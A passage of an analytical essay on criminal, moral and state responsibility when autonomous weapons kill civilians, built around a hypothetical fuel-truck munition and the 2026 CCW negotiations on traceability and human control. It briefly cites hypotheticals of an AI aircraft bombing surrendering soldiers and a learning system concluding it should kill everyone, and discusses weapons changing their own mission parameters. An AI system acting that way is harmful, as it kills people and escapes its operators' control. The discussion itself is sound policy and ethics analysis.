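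Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before launch matters for liability. The drone's software has learned to recognize a category of target, but nobody has shown it the particular object it will attack. Criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the drone kills in an unforeseeable way while nobody can observe it.

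The two partly answer different questions. Someone responsible for obeying the law of armed conflict can break it without committing a crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that a jammed drone's attack could violate that law but doubts that a court could punish anyone for it.

Schmitt's view can lead to convictions only if the weapon is predictable enough that deciding to launch it counts as deciding what it will do. Schmitt has argued that autonomous weapons may malfunction, as a missile does when it loses guidance, but "will not 'go rogue'". McDougall reports that Schmitt later became concerned about very advanced learning systems, after hearing from an expert who could not entirely rule out a future system learning that it was more efficient to kill everyone.

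His view also requires a guilty state of mind, so either the commander was virtually certain of the harm or the court must accept recklessness. The former American military lawyer Charles Dunlap tries to avoid this problem by arguing that deploying a weapon expected to launch attacks unforeseeably is itself a punishable breach. McDougall replies that no test can cover everything and the law doesn't require a perfect weapon, so a commander could lawfully launch a weapon that later fails in a way nobody predicted. Even if the commander broke the rules on precautions, that alone would not be a war crime.

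Castellanos-Jankiewicz's conclusion depends on the weapon continuing to attack after it loses its link, which engineers can prevent by making it abort. It also depends on the commander's inputs before launch revealing too little about her intent, which is often but not always the case. The crime of attacking civilians doesn't require her to choose a particular victim, because it covers attacks on "the civilian population as such". If she set the munition to attack dairy tankers, her signed settings show her intent even if the enemy jammed it a second after launch.

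His argument is much stronger when the chosen category is lawful and nobody foresaw the error. Commanders who chose a lawful category but knew that the weapon often made such errors fall between these cases.

### Three versions of the fuel-truck mission

In the first version, the commander wants to cut off a town's food and sets the munition to attack civilian milk tankers. In the second, she wants to destroy fuel trucks but knows the software often mistakes milk tankers for them. In the third, the software has passed thorough tests, everyone has followed the rules, and an unforeseeable fault causes the strike.

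| Version | Engineer | Commander | Her superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate targeting of civilians | Guilty if she adapted the software to help | Guilty | Liable if she should have known and failed to act |
| Known high error rate | Hard to convict, even if recklessness is enough | Could be guilty if recklessness is enough; otherwise only if the harm was virtually certain | Liable only if the commander committed a crime and she failed to act |
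| Unforeseeable failure | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not liable |

The first version is the easiest to prosecute. The time between the commander's decision and the driver's death makes little difference, and the records make it hard for the commander to blame the machine.

The second version includes the commander who keeps using version 12 after an inquiry has found that it mistakes dusty milk tankers for fuel trucks. McDougall argues that once it becomes apparent that a programming error makes a weapon attack indiscriminately, whoever decides to keep using it probably has the state of mind required for both attacking civilians and killing them. This argument is convincing if version 12 attacks almost every dusty tanker and the road is full of them. If the fault only raises the share of wrong strikes from 5% to 15%, the ICC might well acquit the commander, because she was far from certain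 that the next strike would hit a civilian.

A national court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt could still convict her if she had a safer alternative, because the risk would then be hard to justify.

In the third version, nobody is guilty. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof concludes that existing international law allows no criminal liability if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Some lawyers see nothing wrong with this, since an exhausted soldier who mistakes a civilian for a fighter also commits no war crime. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller similarly compares human mistakes with those involving autonomous weapons. Bo disputes his account in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025).

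The comparison with the soldier is a good reason not to convict the commander after the first strike. It doesn't excuse her if she launches the same software again after learning of the fault, because her situation then matches the second version of the case.

Others would change the law. Neha Jain's proposal, which McDougall discusses, would make the commander who authorises a weapon's use in an operation liable if she should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Geoffrey Corn would instead hold the officials who buy and field the weapon accountable for failures they could have foreseen during review and testing. Either change could make it easier to convict people in the second version, and might encourage officials to ask harder questions before they sign.

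Neither would apply to the third version, because nobody in it was careless. A state could get a conviction only by punishing someone who did her job properly, and the commander would be an easy choice because her name is on the launch order. Without a conviction, the driver's family would have to seek compensation from the state or the manufacturer.

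## How should responsibility be divided when every phase contributed to the harm?

If no court convicts anyone of killing the tanker's driver, his family can still ask who should explain his death, who deserves blame and who should pay. These questions are hardest to answer when several people made mistakes in different phases. Some philosophers think they have no fair answer when the weapon is sufficiently autonomous, because nobody had enough control over it.

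### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. Put together, it runs:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it.
2. Engineers lose control of a machine that learns or makes its own choices.
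3. A commander who sends the machine into action doesn't control those choices either.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because punishing it would be meaningless.
5. In a just war, someone must be responsible for each death.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

The last two steps are Sparrow's. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up learning machines, so it would have to deal with the gap through morality and law.

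Matthias says a person has control when she knows the relevant facts, decides freely and has alternatives. A machine's maker normally passes control to the user through a manual that describes what the machine will do. If she uses a candle properly, she answers for the fire if it burns down her house, but the maker answers if the candle explodes. No manual can describe a machine that keeps learning, though. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer can show that the algorithm was sound.

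Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets. Even if they didn't, they control its choices no more than parents control their grown children. A commander answers for artillery shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame her for a machine that really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to bear responsibility themselves.

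Step 5 rests on respect for the dead. Sparrow writes that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why.

This argument mostly doesn't apply to the fuel-truck munition, because engineers freeze its software before launch and it doesn't choose its own goals. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray, and that wars include accidents for which nobody is responsible. He objected to weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible.

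### Controlling the risk

Matthias considered the reply that engineers can predict a learning machine's errors statistically, but dismissed it because a statistic doesn't guarantee that the machine will avoid a particular error. Yet a commander who launches the munition relies on such statistics.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) uses this point to reply to step 3. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where she gives a certain order and in none where she doesn't. She therefore controls whether people on the road face a risk of being hit, but not whether the munition hits a particular milk tanker, since the same order might destroy a fuel truck on a similar day. He argues that her control over the risk is enough to partly ground her responsibility, as long as she had a real choice about launching.

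The reply is convincing about control, but Himmelreich sets aside the question of what a commander has to know. That question matters if the manufacturer gave her a false error rate.

He also defines the gap more precisely than earlier writers. A machine creates a gap only if nobody is responsible for what it did and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. If nobody would have blamed a careful gunner for the same mistake, the munition's strike is a terrible accident but leaves no gap.

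### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

Sparrow considers each candidate for responsibility separately. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among a weapon's creators and its users' civilian and military superiors. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with robot swarms, similarly argues that even with ordinary weapons, no one person controls every step from finding a target to assessing the damage. It concludes that each person's responsibility should match their actual ability and authority.

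But dividing responsibility can leave very little for each person. If four people each made a small, forgivable mistake, none of them may deserve much blame for the driver's death. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) connects the gap to this "many hands" problem, which business ethicists have long discussed in relation to companies. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "deflationists" for people who think existing institutions can cope with whatever uncertainty remains, and "fatalists" for those who think the gap can't be closed.

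The deflationists are mostly right about the munition, since investigators can find the people involved and say what each did wrong, as they do after a plane crash. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that some human will almost always be responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. This is too broad, because it would make that person responsible even for a fault that the manufacturer had hidden.

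Another solution is to agree beforehand on who will be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a president or general should sign a "blank check". As a condition of office, she would accept the blame, and the praise, for whatever the army's autonomous robots did. Her consent would make her responsible even for harm she didn't cause, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for her officers' actions. If nobody will sign, the army shouldn't deploy the robots.

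Champagne and Tonkens concede that this resembles scapegoating, but argue that informed consent makes it fair. They also address the worry that a disgraced signatory would simply be replaced, replying that fewer people would sign after each disaster.

Their proposal would work well for explaining a failure or resigning over it, but it works badly for criminal punishment, because a prison sentence for another person's crime is unjust even if the person serving it volunteered. Ambitious people might also sign without understanding the risk. An engineer who knows that a general will take the blame has less reason to check her own work.

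### Schwarz's objection

All these replies are meant to identify someone to hold responsible so that armies can go on using the weapons. The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks this aim is too narrow. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) wrote that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" from warfare saturated with AI. She developed the point in September 2026 in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs. She argues that work on "responsible AI" mostly concerns what a weapon needs to comply with the law, and that lawful acts can still be unethical. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force owe an answer to everyone it affects and must see them as human beings rather than data points. She would ask whether what armed forces are doing now is likely to make the future more violent.

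Her objection applies even to a fuel-truck mission in which nobody makes a mistake. Suppose cheap munitions with good paperwork lead an army to fly 100 missions a week instead of five. Every mission might be lawful while the number of dead drivers rises, and no rule for dividing responsibility after a single strike would reveal the increase. Someone has to answer for the decision to fight this way. But her objection doesn't help an investigator divide responsibility between an engineer and an intelligence officer, so armies still need rules for single strikes.

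### What each rule encourages

**The launching commander answers for everything.** The US Army comes close to this rule when it holds commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do", a line Himmelreich quotes. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, an American defence institute in Hawaii, also calls for reasserting the responsibilities of command. It warns that confidence scores and procedural checks can become a "moral car wash" for leaders, letting them feel that the violence was technically authorised and not their own.

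If the commander alone answers for any harm, everyone knows before launch who will be held responsible, and she has good reason to ask hard questions. But she can't inspect the training images, and the engineers lose nothing if their figures are wrong. She also has a reason to hide mistakes, since all of them count against her, including other people's. She becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures she had little control over, while everyone else escapes it.

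**Each person answers for what he or she controlled.** This is the fairest rule for blame, and it encourages people to do their own jobs carefully and keep records. But it also encourages them to define those jobs narrowly, and a commander could reduce her responsibility by giving up control, for instance by using the weapon without a video link. The rule therefore has to cover what people should have controlled as well as what they did.

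Faults that fall between two people's jobs can still be missed. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, proposes named accountability roles, audits, deployment thresholds and a NATO standard for evaluation. He examined how these measures might have changed eight cases from 1988 to 2025. Each measure addressed a type of failure that had occurred, but none was enough alone.

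**The state pays for the harm, whether or not any individual is at fault.** International law contains part of this rule in the Articles on State Responsibility, which a UN commission of lawyers completed in 2001. A state answers for its own armed forces, whether or not they use autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state answers for a militia only if it had "effective control" over the operation, and that financing and equipping the militia isn't enough. A government could therefore avoid responsibility by giving the munitions to someone else.

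The state is responsible only if it also broke an obligation, and an honest mistake made after proper precautions may not be a breach. Crootof's "war torts" would make states responsible for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual had criminal intent. Compensating the driver's family in every case would go further, because it would also cover accidents in which nobody broke the law.

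Nayak and colleagues' draft treaty language for cyber weapons shows how an exception can undo a no-fault rule. It would make a state responsible for harm its weapon causes within the limits the state authorised, even if no human took part in the targeting decision. But the state could avoid responsibility by proving that the weapon scored high enough on a measure of human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. If the same text covered the munition, a state with good controls would not be responsible when the munition left its search area and hit a village, so a no-fault rule should not include this exception.

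Only the state can change what happens in every phase, so making it pay compensation gives it a reason to fix the weakest phase. But the compensation may be too small to have that effect. If six wrong strikes cost $200,000 each in compensation and better software costs $5 million, the state saves $3.8 million by doing nothing. Individuals also face no consequences unless the state disciplines them separately.

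States often avoid paying, too. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven documented cyber operations attributed to states and found almost no compensation or legal consequences, even though the technical evidence of who was behind them was fairly strong. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

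Matthias's candle example suggests that the manufacturer should also answer for the harm if the munition performs worse than documented. If it performs as documented, the army answers for using it. American practice tends to protect manufacturers. Champagne and Tonkens note that the military certifies its equipment as fit for service, which leaves the operator with sole responsibility. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected a suit by relatives of the airliner's victims against companies that had built the Aegis system.

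A company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to test honestly and report problems. It also has a reason to write warnings that cover everything, because, as Sparrow argues, disclosing a limitation shifts responsibility to whoever deploys the weapon. Courts should therefore count only warnings that a commander can act on, such as a measured error rate on dusty roads. Even then, a bankrupt company can't pay, and a solvent one may recover the cost by charging the army more.

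### One strike with four faults

Suppose investigators looking into the driver's death find the following:

- The manufacturer documented that the stricter match threshold wrongly accepts 0.2% of civilian vehicles. Its own later test on dusty roads gave 1%, but its staff withheld the result from the army.
- Intelligence staff expected 190 civilian vehicles on the road during the mission. A bridge had closed nearby the day before, and there were 380.
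- The operator had time to veto the strike but missed the alert. The commander had also told her to watch a camera drone on a second screen.
- Two weeks earlier, another unit had hit a milk tanker with the same software and its commander hadn't reported it. A report would have led the army to withdraw that version.

For the first two faults, it is possible to calculate how many civilian vehicles the software should be expected to nominate as targets:

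| Share of civilian vehicles wrongly accepted | 190 civilian vehicles | 380 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as documented | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 1%, the true rate | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Together the two faults raised the expected number tenfold, from 0.38 to 3.8, an increase of 3.42. The error rate alone would have added 1.52 and the traffic alone 0.38. The remaining 1.52 exists only because both faults occurred on the same day, and arithmetic can't determine who is responsible for it. The intelligence staff's share of the increase is 11% if this remainder is assigned to the manufacturer and 56% if it is assigned to them. Splitting the remainder evenly makes the manufacturer's share two thirds, which is a reasonable way to divide the costs but doesn't measure blame.

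Percentages are even less useful for the other two faults. Either a veto or a report two weeks earlier would have been enough to save the driver, so the death can't be split into a part caused by each omission.

| | Commander answers for everything | Each answers for what they controlled | State pays | Manufacturer also pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong error rate | Commander, though the company misled her | Company staff who withheld the later test | State | Company |
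| Denser traffic | Commander | Intelligence staff; also the commander if she knew about the bridge | State | State |
| Missed alert | Commander | Operator in part; commander for the second screen | State | State; also the company if its interface hid the alert |
| Unreported incident | Commander, though she couldn't have known | The other unit's commander | State | State |
| What the family gets | One explanation, perhaps no money | Several explanations, perhaps no money | Money, perhaps no explanation | Money, with two possible payers |
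| Who escapes | Everyone else | Anyone whose job stopped short of the hand-over | The company and all individuals | Individuals in the company and the army |

An army can combine these rules, because they suit different kinds of responsibility. The commander should have to explain the whole mission, including the parts she didn't control, since she is best placed to get answers from the others. Blame and discipline should depend on what each party controlled. The state should pay the family promptly, without making them prove which fault killed the driver, and then recover part of the money from the manufacturer. The purchase contract can set the formula for that part in advance, so the state and the manufacturer don't spend years arguing over the 1.52. This combination still fails if the state refuses to pay and no court can force it to.

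### Why public opinion doesn't settle it

*The Accountability Horizon* cites evidence from Noh that laypeople spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems. This finding fits with sharing responsibility, and it matters to a government that wants the public to accept its rules, but it doesn't show who ought to answer for the harm.

People can judge only the facts they have, so someone who blames the operator for missing an alert may change their mind after learning about the second screen. If a survey asks participants to divide 100 points among the programmer, the operator and the commander, they can blame one person more only by blaming another less, even though two people in the tanker case could each have prevented the death. And if the public assigned 30% of the responsibility to the munition and a court did the same, nobody would pay that share of the damages.

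### Looking for holes before launch

An army can check how it has divided responsibility before anyone dies. Holland Michel suggests thinking about an "accountability surface", by analogy with a computer system's "attack surface", which describes its exposure to hackers. The accountability surface includes every point at which someone could have to answer for harm, and its size depends on whether people actually do answer at those points, whatever the armed forces promise. Adding people to the process doesn't necessarily enlarge it, because it may become harder to tell who is responsible. A weapon that causes fewer accidents can still shrink it if nobody answers for the accidents that remain.

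To use the idea, planners list every way the weapon could fail and every way a person could fail while using it, then ask who would bear final responsibility for each failure. For the Patriot, that would have meant naming someone to answer for the classification criteria before any crew relied on them.

For the fuel-truck munition, the exercise shows gaps in the combined rules. The company's staff should have sent the later test result, but perhaps nobody in the army had the job of asking for it. The engineers knew the true error rate and the intelligence staff could have learned about the bridge, but only someone who received both figures could have seen the tenfold increase. A named officer on the commander's staff should therefore have to redo the calculation whenever either figure changes. If the commander who hid the earlier strike has since left the army, the oversight office should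 have to explain why its checks missed that strike.

Some failures will have no culprit even after this exercise. Holland Michel describes how an error early in a chain of decisions can pass several people who could not have detected it. He recommends having a plan for unexpected failures. For the munition, the plan should at least include who will visit the driver's family and which budget will pay them.

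## What have states agreed about each phase?

In September 2026 states agreed on a non-binding text that addresses all three phases. Just before adopting it, they removed several parts that would have helped an investigator. No treaty specifies how an army should divide responsibility for an autonomous weapon.

### The convention and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states. Its restrictions are in five protocols on particular kinds of weapons, so the obvious way to regulate autonomous weapons would be to add a sixth. Members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto.

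States set up the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the group could draft the contents of possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, drew up a "rolling text" in 2024, and delegates revised it over the following two years.

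The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026, although the meeting ended early the next morning, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock. A week later, at a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference, delegates discussed what they thought they had gained and lost, according to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

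### The elements, phase by phase

The table lists the main elements of the group's draft of 18 December 2025 by phase. The last column shows what happened to each one in the final report, according to the chair, delegations and observers.

| Phase | December 2025 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Design-time: engineering | Legal review of new weapons | Kept |
| | Another review after changes that significantly affect targeting | Removed |
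| | Realistic testing, and training for commanders and operators | States must still be able to understand a weapon's effects; France missed technical detail on testing |
| | Measures against bias in data | Kept |
| Design-time: mission settings | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Not among the losses that delegations listed |
| Runtime | No significant change of mission parameters by the system without a human | Removed |
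| | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself | Not among the losses that delegations listed |
| Post-engagement | Internal investigation and reporting of possible violations | Not among the losses that delegations listed |

The elements that nobody listed as lost may still have become vaguer. Norway said the report contains only some of the measures needed to keep weapons under human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the report mostly restates general principles and lacks specific guidance for people who develop and use the weapons.

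Under the December draft, states "should" carry out legal reviews, but by 4 September the paragraph used the stronger "must". Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, put on record that "must" refers only to obligations a state already has. On that reading, the change creates no new obligation for Türkiye, and parties to the protocol already had to carry out reviews under Article 36.

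It is less clear what states have to review. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would have fallen outside the old wording. The final text covers components "operating together", which might make the station subject to legal review. The chair said both wordings meant the same thing. If he is wrong, reviewers will have to examine many more components, and may examine each less carefully.

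The draft named the same limits on mission settings that the commander gives the fuel-truck munition, but it gave no numbers for them. A munition that searches a 10 by 10 km area for 40 minutes could comply, and so could one that searches a whole province for a week, if the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control its effects.

The December draft would also have restricted the weapons to military objects. That restriction was gone by July, as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out. The ICRC wanted to restore it in a narrower form, allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An army fuel truck would probably qualify, but a dairy tanker temporarily carrying the army's diesel would not, because it might be carrying milk again by the time the munition reaches it. The rule makes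 sense for weapons that people instruct in advance, because an object's nature changes much less often than its use.

For runtime, the draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself, but it did not require an operator with a veto. The fuel-truck munition would therefore comply if it shut itself down after 40 minutes, even if nobody could recall it.

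It did require that a weapon not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This requirement was still in the text on 1 September, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it. Three days later, in a session the United Nations transcribed, Türkiye said it understood the paragraph to mean that a weapon could still act autonomously within parameters a person had authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. That reading seems right, since the munition has to choose its own flight path, though it shouldn't move the boundary of its search area.

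The following week, France and Norway both said the limit was missing. Norway said the limit and several other measures had not reached "sufficient maturity in time". Losing the limit matters most for AI agents that revise their own plans, because it dealt directly with software that changes its instructions during a mission.

For the period after an attack, the draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated the law of armed conflict. An army could therefore leave out an incident that it blames on a technical error. The draft also did not require independent investigators. France said states still needed to work out how to put accountability into practice.

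### What happened to traceability

Traceability means, roughly, that people can follow a weapon's action back to the data and decisions that led to it. The December draft did not mention traceability and contained no explicit duty to keep logs. Ireland recalled that the chair's text of 5 June 2026 recognised the need for traceability. Paragraph 39(c) of the draft final report, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) dates to 7 July, included it. The ICRC described that paragraph as requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

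The final text dropped the requirement in 39(c). Human Rights Watch reported after the adoption that the text no longer refers to any of the four qualities. At the preparatory meeting, Norway and Cuba listed all four as missing, and Ireland and Brazil listed traceability, predictability and reliability. Mexico said it would have liked a stronger result on traceability. No delegation disputed that the qualities were missing.

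Brazil added that the traceability language had been in every previous version of the rolling text, but the December draft did not include it. That draft contained the formulations on which the group had provisionally found consensus, so agreement on traceability was probably weak well before the last week.

The Washington Post reconstructed the final changes to the text from documents and three people familiar with the talks, and other outlets summarised its article. According to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively during the last 15 hours. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Tan (2026) adds that the UN cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. The two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled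 to keep up with the changes. The negotiators also deleted a provision for people to review AI-identified military targets before a strike.

Human Rights Watch likewise names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. In public, Austria said only that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The two countries therefore probably led the effort, but the public accounts don't establish which of them first asked to remove traceability, or why.

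A state can oppose the requirement in Geneva without opposing the practice at home. The US Senate's draft defence bill, for example, includes a record-keeping requirement. According to Tan's summary, several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive also resemble those that the negotiators deleted. As of late September, the government had not published the directive's replacement. A state may be willing to keep records for its own investigators but unwilling to give other states a standard for judging those records.

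A general traceability requirement would have given other states a reason to ask an army how it could trace a particular strike, even without specifying which data to keep. Under the current text, an army could let the munition's only log burn, open an internal inquiry, and report that it found no evidence of a violation. Lawyers can argue that the duty to investigate already implies a duty to keep some records, because a state can't investigate effectively without them. But an explicit requirement would have been much harder for an army to evade.

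### Is existing law enough?

At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that the law of armed conflict applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also expects such weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying the law but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

Türkiye joined the consensus on similar terms. It said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said nothing in the report should force anyone to share source code or training data, and the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

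Türkiye is right that constant control can't be the test, since even the Phalanx fires without it. The draft had asked only for "context-appropriate" judgement and control. It is harder to decide what a state must do in the other phases when nobody can control the weapon in flight. If each state sets its own requirements, as Russia proposes, one army might require a narrow search area and a fresh traffic estimate while another requires only a commander's signature.

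The United States praised the report, especially its characterisation of autonomous weapons and its treatment of human judgement, but said the group had run out of time on other questions, including when and how to review modified weapons. The United States wanted several more years of work, with subgroups for legal and technical problems and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges could help engineers and lawyers learn from other countries' mistakes, but a state with something to hide could decline to take part.

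The ICRC argues that new rules are necessary. In its working paper, it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, because it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. The fuel-truck munition would remain legal under this ban because it responds to trucks, even though its strikes can kill drivers. The swarm near Bakhmut would be illegal if its maker described it accurately. The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, but the final text did not keep such a prohibition.

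Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, objected to the legal status of the measures as well as their content. The draft asked states to test weapons and train operators "in addition to their legal obligations", which implied that these steps were not themselves obligations. In its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), the coalition asked the group to delete those words so that the measures could become legal requirements.

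Austria was disappointed with the final text but considered it a solid basis for negotiating a treaty. It argued that another round of discussions would not settle the remaining disputes. Norway agreed that negotiators could deal with the missing elements later.

Singapore made the best case for waiting, arguing that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out. Such a treaty would do little to change those states' own conduct, at least at first, but it could still bind many other armies and the companies that supply them. Waiting for the most capable states to join also gives them little reason to hurry.

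### The November conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states during the November conference, but that count isn't directly comparable because it includes states that were merely open to a binding treaty.

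The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that day that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and that most states then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen supported a more ambitious deadline of one year.

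By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. On Friday a new version suggested a "framework protocol", but few people seemed to know what that meant. Supporters of a treaty then made concessions, first accepting a mix of binding and non-binding provisions and later dropping the presumption that the result would be a protocol.

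At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to including prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons, while the United States favoured voluntary norms. Both opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but according to Løvold, it was Russia that refused the final compromise on the word "negotiate". A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New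 Zealand and Panama) had led the push for a binding protocol.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots warned that delay would put civilians at risk.

The Swiss have a point, because the group now has to produce an instrument, whereas before it only had to list what one might contain. But a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument doesn't commit states to binding rules, and any member can still block them in 2028. Løvold concludes that states which want such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. A majority there wouldn't need Russian or American consent to restore traceability and the ban on weapons changing their own mission parameters. Neither country would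 have to join, however, and South Africa, which wants a treaty, has warned that competing forums could deepen the divisions between states.
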